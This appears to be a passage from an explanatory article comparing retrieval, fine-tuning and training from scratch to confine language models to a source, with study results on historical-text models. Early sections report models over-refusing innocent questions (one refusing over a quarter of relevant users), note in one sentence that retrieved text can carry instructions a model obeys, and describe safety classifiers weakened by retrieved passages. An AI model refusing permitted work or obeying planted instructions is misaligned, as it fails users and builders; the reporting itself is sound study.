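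Retrieved documents can also make a model too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that harmful text among the retrieved passages could lead models to refuse innocent questions, depending on the model and the subject. For example, a student who asks an encyclopedia's assistant about the history of poison gas might get no answer.

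### Skills the product never needed

In late 2023, the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, had a chatbot that answered questions unrelated to cars. According to The Autopian, the chatbot, labelled "Powered by ChatGPT", helped people write Python programs to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The dealer had no use for this ability, but it came with the model. The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support* reported that the chatbot soon began to turn away unrelated questions.

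Restricting the dealer's documents would not have prevented this, because the model didn't need a document to write the program. The chatbot needed a rule about which tasks to accept, and models vary greatly in how well they keep to such rules. Lei and colleagues used system prompts to turn general models into 21 single-purpose assistants. The prompts listed what each assistant should do and must refuse, with examples. The researchers then asked 3,351 plainly unrelated questions, taken from a standard set of exam questions, and some that the assistants were supposed to answer. These are the results in English for six of the 20 open models:

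| Model | Refused unrelated questions | Accepted relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 99.5% |

Mistral kept to its subject best, but turned away more than a quarter of the users it was meant to help. Qwen 3 235B did almost perfectly at both, so a system prompt can be enough for ordinary users if the model follows it well. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same instructions, still answered most of the unrelated questions. The figures don't cover users who deliberately try to get around the rules.

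### What builders add, and how well it works

The easiest way to keep a model on topic is through the system prompt. Anthropic's *Before building with Claude* lists staying on topic and redirecting unrelated questions as tasks for a car insurance assistant, separate from supplying the insurance facts through retrieval. Lei and colleagues found that adding short reminders to the prompt made models better at refusing unrelated questions, with a 41% improvement for Llama 3.3.

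Instructions are less dependable for safety. Yu and colleagues told their assistants to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and again before answering. With Wikipedia as the source, this raised Llama 3.2's refusals of harmful requests from 86% to 97%, almost its level without retrieval, and Qwen's from 68% to 84%. But GPT-4o mini's refusals fell from 85% to 76%. A sensible instruction can have the wrong effect, as also happened with the request for accurate summaries, and a builder can find this out only by testing it with the product's own model and documents. Retrieved text can also contain instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from the product.

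A second control checks the question before it reaches the main model. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes a check that detects unrelated questions. A language model writes thousands of imaginary system prompts, each with relevant and irrelevant questions, and a small classifier is trained on these to detect whether a question fits the product's stated purpose. The builder needs no record of real users' questions, so the check can be ready at launch.

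Screening sources for harmful content is a poor substitute for screening the questions. When Nawal and colleagues gave the safety model Llama Guard 3 each request together with the retrieved page, it stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. It relied mostly on the request. Given the pages alone, it flagged only 39.4% of those that directly helped with something harmful.

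Adding retrieved text can also make the model that checks for harmful questions less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the model, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Builders can avoid the problem by checking the question before retrieval, as GOV.UK Chat does.

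The last control checks the answer before the user sees it. This catches failures whatever their cause, including harmful answers prompted by harmless pages. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, 47.1% of the open models' answers to harmful requests were at least partly harmful when the models had fetched a page. With Llama Guard 3 checking the answers, 5.1% still got through, but it also wrongly flagged between 21% and 25% of acceptable answers. Those were all replies to harmful requests, so it would probably flag a smaller share of replies to ordinary questions, but a public service would want to measure that before using it.

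Retrieved passages can also make safety checks on answers less accurate. She and colleagues found that including passages changed 8.4% of verdicts on answers, and in a sample of 150 changes they judged by hand, 64% were for the worse. A safety check should therefore be given only the question and the answer. A check that the source supports the answer, like WikiChat's, needs the passages, so a product that uses both checks should run them separately. Neither is designed to detect when a summary has turned the findings of a 26-week trial into general advice. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers instruct models to report findings in the past tense, but they have not tested whether this helps.

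All these controls leave the model's abilities in place. After the car dealer restricted its chatbot, the model behind it could still write programs about fluid flow. A developer would have to change the weights to remove such an ability, or leave the subject out of the training text to prevent it.

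## Fine-tuning a general model on the source

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but in practice it adds to what the model knows and, like retrieval, doesn't limit it. A model fine-tuned on Wikipedia or a set of old books is still a general model with additional training on those texts.

### What further training changes

The simplest way to fine-tune a model on a corpus is continued pretraining, which repeats the method of pretraining on the new text. The model predicts each next piece of the text, and the training program measures its error, or loss:

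$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to each piece that came next. The program then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive in a model with billions of them. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains. Where the model used a matrix *W*, it now uses

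$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they would contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. Subtracting *BA* restores the original model exactly, so LoRA can't have deleted anything from it.

Full fine-tuning changes the model's existing weights, but usually by small amounts, and the loss doesn't reward forgetting because it measures only how well the model predicts the new text. Some earlier knowledge may fade as a side effect, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Builders can't rely on this to limit a model to a source, because the model may lose useful skills while keeping the facts they wanted to exclude. They generally try to prevent it by making smaller changes to the weights or by mixing general text into the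 new training data.

### MonadGPT, a modern model with an old style

MonadGPT, a chatbot from 2023, imitates a 17th-century scholar. According to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it is a version of the modern model Mistral-Hermes 2, fine-tuned on 11,000 early modern texts in English, French and Latin.

When asked to name the planets, MonadGPT replied, "The six Planets are, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, and the Sun", and added that the Moon was also a planet. It told a user who felt unwell that the cause might be melancholy, vapours in the brain or a cold liver.

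Mistral learned from modern text, which surely included Neptune, and the fine-tuning only made an older answer more likely. For this reason, *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), a paper about a model trained from scratch on old Chinese books, doesn't count MonadGPT among the models that have a cutoff. MonadGPT sometimes slips into nearly modern English. Some of its style also comes from the prompt, which describes it as a very old chatbot and instructs it to use archaic language. The page shows no answers without that instruction, so it's hard to say how much the fine-tuning achieved by itself.

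*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tests how convincingly a fine-tuned model can imitate writing from a particular period. The researchers spent $29.50 fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about 200 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They chose subjects that people understood differently then, such as beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Experts then saw four answers to each question and tried to identify the one from a real book of the period. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of two ordinary models the remaining 14%.

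Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the experts still picked the imitation less often than the real passage. In an earlier test, a program that estimates a text's date from its style rated a fine-tuned model's writing as very similar to real period prose. A builder who checked only the style could miss modern ideas in the text.

### The first comparison with retrieval

Fine-tuning might still be a good way to teach a model the facts in a source. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023; presented at the EMNLP conference in 2024) was one of the earliest studies of the question. It compared fine-tuning with retrieval on three models with 7 billion weights each: Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2.

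"Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?" compares the two methods on multiple-choice exam questions in anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, using Wikipedia articles on those subjects as the source. For fine-tuning, the researchers continued pretraining the models on the articles for up to five passes. For retrieval, they added up to five passages from the articles to the prompt. They ran each test with and without sample questions in the prompt, which gave 30 comparisons.

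Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 comparisons. On anatomy, for example, Mistral scored 55.6% unaided, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval. With both, it scored 65.9%. Across the 30 comparisons, using both beat retrieval alone eight times, tied five times and lost 17 times.

The retrieval scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the score from whichever number of passages worked best on each test. On one chemistry test, for example, Llama 2 scored 37% without retrieval, 28% with one passage and 38% with five.

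The models had probably seen much of this material in pretraining, so the researchers also wrote a test on new information. GPT-4 produced 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's coverage of events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' cutoffs. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on the original text and another on the text with ten paraphrases of each passage:

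| Method | Mistral | Llama 2 | Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the text | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval, original model | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Retrieval, fine-tuned on the text | 81.0% | 32.6% | 82.0% |
| Retrieval, fine-tuned with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Retrieval was far more accurate than fine-tuning, which made all three models worse at using the retrieved passages. The decline was largest for Llama 2, which did worse than guessing after fine-tuning on the plain text. The test favored retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the index. But accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, which suggests that fine-tuning failed partly because the training text stated each fact in too few ways.

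### Why a fact needs many wordings

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "Uranus was discovered in 1781 by William Herschel". Training on it makes the model more likely to predict "William Herschel" after the preceding words. But if a user asks, "What did Herschel find in 1781?", the model has to predict "Uranus" from "Herschel", which the sentence did not train it to do. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", a problem researchers call the reversal curse.

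Training a model repeatedly on the same sentence mostly teaches it the wording. In the experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, the loss dropped sharply each time a model started another pass through the text, a sign that it was memorising. Paraphrases make the model predict the same fact from different starting points. In pretraining, a model sees popular facts stated in different ways on thousands of web pages, but a company's manual may state a rule only once.

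Later work has tried far more than ten paraphrases. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages as explanations, discussions, case studies and other forms. With five rewrites of each passage, the trained model correctly answered 58.2% of questions about the passages without seeing the text. With 27, it answered 70.7%. The researchers also tried as many as 3,200.

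### Unfamiliar facts and invented answers

Even when a model learns new facts, it may become less reliable about old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They sampled 170 answers to each of a large set of factual questions and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

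The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, when it had learned most of the familiar facts and few of the others. As training continued and the model learned the rest, accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

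Here *N* is the number of training examples, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If the model learns another tenth of the examples, all of them unknown, accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points.

When every training example was unknown to the model, it correctly answered 95.6% of questions about its best-known facts after a short run, but 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage also spread between subjects, so that learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to answer without any basis in what it knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another possible mechanism, in which learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more likely even in unrelated contexts.

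This finding is a concern for anyone who wants to fine-tune a model on a source to teach it facts it lacks. But the experiment used only one model and trained it on short question-and-answer pairs, with no rephrased versions of the facts and no general text mixed in. Stopping training early also avoided most of the harm, though by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

### Rewriting a small corpus hundreds of times

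The strongest case for training comes from synthetic continued pretraining, in which one language model rewrites a small corpus into a much larger one and another model trains on the result. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method using a corpus of 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens.

The EntiGraph program first prompts GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in a document. It then prompts GPT-4 to write a passage about how each pair is related in the document, and does the same for groups of three. A document with 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short text yields a lot of varied writing. The program turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million.

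The rewriting is not supposed to add outside facts, but it can state links that the source leaves implicit. For example, if one sentence says that a drug blocks an enzyme and another says that the enzyme raises blood pressure, a rewritten passage about the drug and blood pressure will state the connection. A model trained only on the original sentences might never make that connection.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the new corpus, mixed with some general text. They then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents:

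| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% |
| Trained on the rewritten corpus | 56.2% |
| Original model with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained model with retrieval | 62.6% |

Training on EntiGraph's rewritten documents achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval (16.7 points compared with 20.9), and combining the two worked best. Training on the original documents made the model slightly worse. When the researchers asked for more detailed summaries from memory, the model trained on the originals mainly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the important points and only a few more errors.

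Retrieval found the right document for 99.6% of the questions, so it had little room to improve. The 8-billion-parameter model's reading comprehension limited its accuracy. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when given the whole document, which suggests that a builder might gain more from a better model than from retrieval or fine-tuning.

### When training matches retrieval

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own ways of studying each document, such as drawing up a timeline or writing a quiz, and then trained it on the results. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. It got 7% right at first, 16% after training on the original articles and 66% after training on the study material. Without either kind of training, it also got 66% when the right article was in its prompt. On questions about financial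 reports, many of which require reasoning or calculation, it got 27% after training on the study material, compared with 44% without training but with the right document in its prompt.

These results came from a tiny part of Wikipedia. When the researchers added more articles, the model's recall of the first ones dropped, even though the total was still under 2% of Wikipedia. It gave plausible wrong answers, such as saying Geoffrey Hinton won an award in 2010 when he had won it in another year.

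They largely solved this by making bigger changes to the weights and adding much more general text. They then trained WikiExpert on a trillion tokens written from six million Wikipedia articles, mixed with a trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data. Its score on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Oumi used to test Google, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, ahead of a Llama model about 50 times its size.

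WikiExpert is probably close to what many people imagine when they hear that an assistant was "trained on Wikipedia", but it started as a general model, and half of its extra training came from other sources. It still missed more than three-quarters of the questions. In the researchers' smaller trials, a larger share of general text had improved the model's recall of Wikipedia.

In 2026 training overtook ordinary retrieval in some tests. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, combined rewritten documents with questions and explained answers. They compared the trained models with the original ones using retrieval, on stories, medical records and financial reports:

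| Documents | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories and articles | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

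Training won five of the six comparisons, mostly by a few points, and the combination won all six. This reverses what Ovadia and colleagues found, probably because the newer method used hundreds of times as much text as the source contained. Some of the gain, though, may have come from practice at answering questions, which the original models didn't have. Training on questions about medical records helped the model with the stories.

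The same problem is more serious in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested three 7-billion-parameter models on events of 2024. Mistral scored 28% unaided, 32% after training on the raw text, 65% with retrieval and 81% after training on questions and answers. But the training questions covered the same events as the test questions, and the model trained on them could only choose between four options, not write an answer for a user.

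On this evidence, training is worth considering for a small, stable corpus that a builder can afford to have rewritten hundreds of times, especially if the product has to work without a search. Larger models need less rewriting. Han and colleagues estimated that a model with 14 billion weights would need about 100 times as much text as the source to match retrieval, while one with 1.7 billion would need about 800 times as much. Retrieval is the better choice for a large or frequently changing corpus. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) summarises earlier work in which retrieval's advantage also grew as facts became rarer. If accuracy matters more than cost, using both gives the best results.

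### One changed fact

Suppose that a university library's handbook says students may borrow books for 21 days, and the library changes this to 14.

With retrieval, when someone changes a rule on a page, the system replaces one passage in the index, and the next prompt contains the new rule. The library still has to find any other page that repeats the old rule, or the search may return that page instead.

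With fine-tuning, the old rule is in the weights. At EntiGraph's rate of about 350 tokens for each token of source, a 100-word page would have become about 35,000 words of training text. Some of it would state consequences of the rule, such as that a book borrowed on 1 March is due on 22 March. The builder would have to regenerate all this text for the new rule, under which that book is due on 15 March, and train the model on it. Training the current model further is quicker, but it may still give the old answer to some wordings of a question. Starting again from the original model is safer, but it means repeating the training for the whole handbook. Either way, the builder should retest other facts, because the new training could have affected the model's answers about them.

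If a library used both retrieval and fine-tuning but updated only the index, the retrieved passage would conflict with what the model learned in training. The prompt would contain "14 days", but the model would have been trained to answer "21 days" in hundreds of different wordings.

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a fact | Replace the passage | Rewrite the page, train again and retest |
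| Removing a document | Delete its passages | Train again from the original model without it |
| Tracing an answer | Look up the passages in the prompt | No passage to look up |
| Cost | Low at first, then a longer prompt for every question | High at first, then short prompts |

For GOV.UK Chat, whose guidance changes often, the ease of updating was reason enough for the Government Digital Service to prefer retrieval.

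The builder can remove a document by retraining only if they recorded which training texts came from it. Even then, the document may have been in the original model's pretraining data. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines a compromise in which each document becomes a small set of added weights, like the LoRA matrices above. The system loads the sets it needs for a question, so the builder could withdraw a document by deleting its set.

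It is harder to make a fine-tuned model's answers traceable to their sources. Han and colleagues found that models learned better when each training text named its source, such as the company and the report. A model trained this way might name a report in its answer, but it would also produce that name from memory and could get it wrong. A product would still have to search for the report to check. Retrieval at least records which texts were in the prompt, although the model may have ignored them.

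The costs depend on how many people use the product. Han and colleagues estimate the computation for training with

$$C\approx 2MD+6ND$$

where *M* is the number of weights in the model that rewrites the corpus, *N* the number in the model that learns from it, and *D* the number of rewritten tokens. With *M* = 70 billion, *N* = 8 billion and *D* = 700 million, this comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18.5 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, if it ran at full speed throughout. In practice it would take longer.

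Reading a prompt takes about 2*N* operations per token. If retrieval adds 2,000 tokens to each prompt, the same 8-billion-weight model needs an extra 3.2 × 10¹³ operations per question. After about four million questions, this extra computation would equal the computation used for training, not counting the search itself. Repeating only the training step after a change in the source would raise that number by another million. A busy service with a fixed corpus might answer that many questions, but a university library probably would not.

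### Fine-tuning for a task

All these problems come from trying to store a source's facts in the weights. Fine-tuning can instead teach a model how to use a source, while the facts stay in the index. WikiChat's small model learned to check claims through this kind of fine-tuning, and Longpre and colleagues trained models to follow the passage rather than their own memory. Such a model doesn't need retraining when the library changes its loan period.

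Builders can also train the search. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned both the encoder that finds passages and the model that writes the answer. Training the two separately or together improved the answers by about the same amount, so the choice depended mainly on how much computing each method needed and whether the training examples identified the right passage.

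Abstaining is another skill that fine-tuning can teach. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the change, it had answered everything and got 43.0% right. As shares of all the questions, this gives

$$\text{right: } 0.587\times 0.618\approx 36\%\qquad \text{wrong: } 0.587\times 0.382\approx 22\%$$

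The model's correct answers fell by about 7 points and its wrong answers by about 35, a trade-off a public service would probably accept. Its accuracy also no longer fell with longer training. However, the model had learned to recognise gaps in its own memory, whereas an assistant with a fixed source has to recognise when the passages it is given don't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues had less success teaching models to do this.

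## Models trained from scratch on a limited body of text

Fine-tuning leaves a model's earlier knowledge in place, so a builder who wants a model trained only on the source has to start with untrained weights. Researchers have done this mostly with old texts, partly because a date sets a clear limit and partly because historians and economists want models with no information about how events turned out. The results show how much text a language model needs and how hard it is to keep other text out.

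### TypewriterLM, trained on text from before 1914

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, June 2026) describes one of the best-documented examples, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights. Its corpus contains about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% comes from books that Harvard's library has digitised, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of London criminal trials.

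The researchers also built their own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer works from a fixed list of tokens, and a list made from modern text would contain modern words. Their list has 32,000 tokens, all taken from the old texts. They then trained the model on 140 billion tokens, or about 2.6 passes through the whole corpus.

At that point TypewriterLM could only continue a text. To make it answer questions, the researchers needed examples of questions with good answers. Builders usually get these from people or from a stronger model, but either would have brought in modern words and opinions. Luo and colleagues therefore took each answer from an old document and checked it against a strict rule:

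$$w\in V(p)\cup A\quad\text{for every word } w \text{ in the answer}$$

Here *V(p)* is the set of words in the source passage *p*, and *A* is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program rejects answers that break the rule, though it makes some allowance for scanning errors and changes in word form.

If the passage reads "The locomotive draws the coaches at forty miles an hour", the answer "The locomotive draws coaches at forty miles an hour" passes. "The train travels at forty miles an hour" fails because "train" and "travels" aren't in the passage, although both words are much older than 1913.

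The researchers made 1,000 examples this way. Claude Opus wrote the questions and people reviewed them. The researchers then added 30 longer dialogues, some from parliamentary debates, for a total of 1,030. They also taught TypewriterLM to write questions for old answers, which produced a second set of 287,860 pairs. They used each set to train a separate chatbot.

The rule limits vocabulary, but modern ideas can often be expressed in old words. A modern model also ranked the candidate answers for the small set and filtered the pairs in the large one, so the selection may favour answers a present-day reader would consider good. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that modern social values could have entered the model without their tests detecting them.

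### What TypewriterLM remembers

To test the cutoff, the researchers took events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They gave each model a short description of an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, judged the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the description, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

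The table also includes Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

| Chatbot | Before its cutoff, strict | Before, relaxed | After its cutoff, strict | After, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
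| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The better TypewriterLM chatbot met the strict standard for about 36 of the 576 events up to 1913 (6%) and for one of the 1,168 later ones. The cutoff clearly works in broad terms, but the low figure for later events doesn't prove that no later material leaked into the corpus. A model that recalls only 6% of the events its corpus should cover would also fail to mention most of the later events that had leaked in.

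A second test measures how improbable a model finds the description of an event, in bits per byte (a byte is roughly a letter):

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\log_2 p(\text{description})}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, while a modern Llama model's scores stayed fairly level across the decades. This test can detect knowledge too weak to produce a correct answer. Unfamiliar words and style also affect the scores, so the test can't rule out leaks either.

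Luo and colleagues also gave the models, before any conversational training, multiple-choice questions on school science and everyday situations. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (7.24 billion weights) | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 (13 billion) | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.55 billion, from 2019) | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
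| Qwen3-4B (4 billion, from 2025) | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Qwen3-4B is little more than half the size of TypewriterLM, but it scored nearly twice as high on both sets of science questions. TypewriterLM matched GPT-2 XL on the harder set, which the researchers interpret as a sign of some ability to reason. This is weak evidence, because both models scored only about three points better than guessing.

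Modern wording accounts for part of the gap. When the researchers rewrote 2,048 of the everyday questions to match the setting and prose style of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen's fell to 54.0%. In a similar check, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with Talkie's design on modern web text. Talkie did worse than the modern model on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

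Unlike limiting retrieval, training on a limited corpus also shapes how a model talks. TypewriterLM defined a wheel as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive", and when asked about "matches", it described the act of matching things and did not mention fire. Both models also reproduce the prejudices of the old texts, and their makers warn that the output can be offensive.

### How later text gets in

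Old books in digital collections carry modern additions, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and notes about donors. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove these. They mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

The rules missed some later volumes of journals and other serials. The researchers selected documents by the main date in the library's records, which for a serial can be the year the series began, so later volumes passed as old ones. When asked for the year of Czechoslovakia's founding, TypewriterLM answered 1918, which the researchers traced to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in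 1789. The researchers haven't found out how the model learned that the International Labour Organization dates from 1919.

Later information also leaked into Talkie, although its makers had screened every document for anachronisms. The model correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. It also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues mention modern introductions and footnotes in old books as one possible source.

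Modern facts can also enter through the software that turns scanned pages into text, because the newest systems use language models that sometimes insert such facts as they copy. Older software doesn't do this, but it makes many mistakes. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on the older software's raw output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

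### Modern knowledge from conversational training

Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie for conversation on questions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books from its own period. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers to a range of new prompts, and trained Talkie to give more answers like those Claude judged better. During this stage, Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained Talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

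Claude was trained on the modern web, so its preferences can pass information from after the cutoff to Talkie. For example, Talkie might give two answers to a question about the continents, one that they have always been where they are and one that they drift. Both ideas were in print by 1930, when most geologists rejected drift, but Claude's training text includes the later finding that drift was right. If Claude rates that answer higher, Talkie becomes more likely to give it, and so learns the outcome of the debate without being trained on any text written after 1930.

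The effect on style is easier to see. After this training, one smaller version of Talkie answered in lists, like a web article. The researchers hope to use models trained on old text as the judges in future.

Conversational training raised Talkie's strict recall of events before its cutoff from 2.9% to 34.5%. Most of this gain probably came from knowledge the model already had, since a model that has only learned to continue text often doesn't answer the question. TypewriterLM's recall also rose, from 0.9% to 6.2%, after conversational training with answers taken only from old documents. But nobody has measured how much of Talkie's gain came from Claude.

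### Checking a cutoff in Polish and Classical Chinese

Models in two other languages show how much work it takes to establish a cutoff. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small Polish models on 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and magazines, for about $104 in rented computing.

Kocur searched the collection for words too recent for the documents' supposed dates. "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents that supposedly dated from 1918 or earlier. Other signs of later text were false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, one loan agreed in 1908 ran until 1968, and the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, including duplicates, or about 2.5% of the text.

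The search still missed translations that avoided modern vocabulary. A Polish translation of Proust from the late 1930s stayed in the corpus because the library's catalogue classified works by literary period and did not record when they were translated. Kocur estimates that the known later material makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus.

The models contain very little information about the world after 1918, but they still generate text about it. When Kocur gave the largest one the beginning of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it dated the event to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It also gave 1669 as the year Poland joined the European Union. Nobody had trained these models to answer questions or to abstain. Still, a builder can't assume that a model will abstain from writing about a subject just because it was missing from the training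 data.

Liu had a harder problem with Lüshi-1840, a Classical Chinese model with 983 million weights, because the books came without publication dates. Liu first used a program that dated many of them by the first dynasty named in the opening lines. It read the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, as the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The corpus was meant to end at 1840, but it included some twentieth-century text and hardly anything from the two centuries before 1840.

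For the second attempt, Claude sorted most of the books by date from their titles, categories and opening lines. It produced only labels, so none of its own writing entered the corpus. Liu then looked again for the late names and phrases that the cleaning rules targeted and found almost none, but as Liu points out, this showed only that the rules had run. A search for other signs of later text found at least four books that may date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

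Liu's tests on the finished model did not detect any of this material, but they showed that the model has less knowledge of the period from about 1820, because the court chronicles that make up much of its later text end around then. A cutoff date therefore describes what the builder tried to exclude, and the model's knowledge may end well before that date.

### How large a Wikipedia-only model could be

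The closest thing to a model trained only on Wikipedia is TiMaGPT, a series of small models introduced in *Time Machine GPT* by Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024). The series has one model for each year from 2011 to 2022, trained on a mix of 40% Wikipedia and 60% dated news articles. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so the researchers could rebuild it as it stood on 31 December of each year.

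They also tried training the 2022 model further on text from an earlier year, which takes less computation than training from scratch. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the names of 310 national leaders. Among models limited to text from two years before a leader took office, the further-trained ones gave the leader's name a much higher probability than those trained from scratch. The same was true of "COVID-19" in models limited to text from before the pandemic. Further training on earlier text had not removed what the 2022 model had learned from later text.

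TiMaGPT is a weak model. On the everyday-situations test it scored 25%, no better than guessing, while GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model of about the same size trained on web pages, scored 31%. On a two-choice test of how physical objects behave, TiMaGPT scored 50% to 52% and GPT-2 Small scored 63%. Drinkall and colleagues suggest that the low scores may come from training on factual text with little variety.

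TiMaGPT beat GPT-2 Small on a test of what pronouns refer to, but all twelve models scored exactly 63.46%. The researchers attributed the lack of variation to the small number of questions. The models may also have given the same answer to every question.

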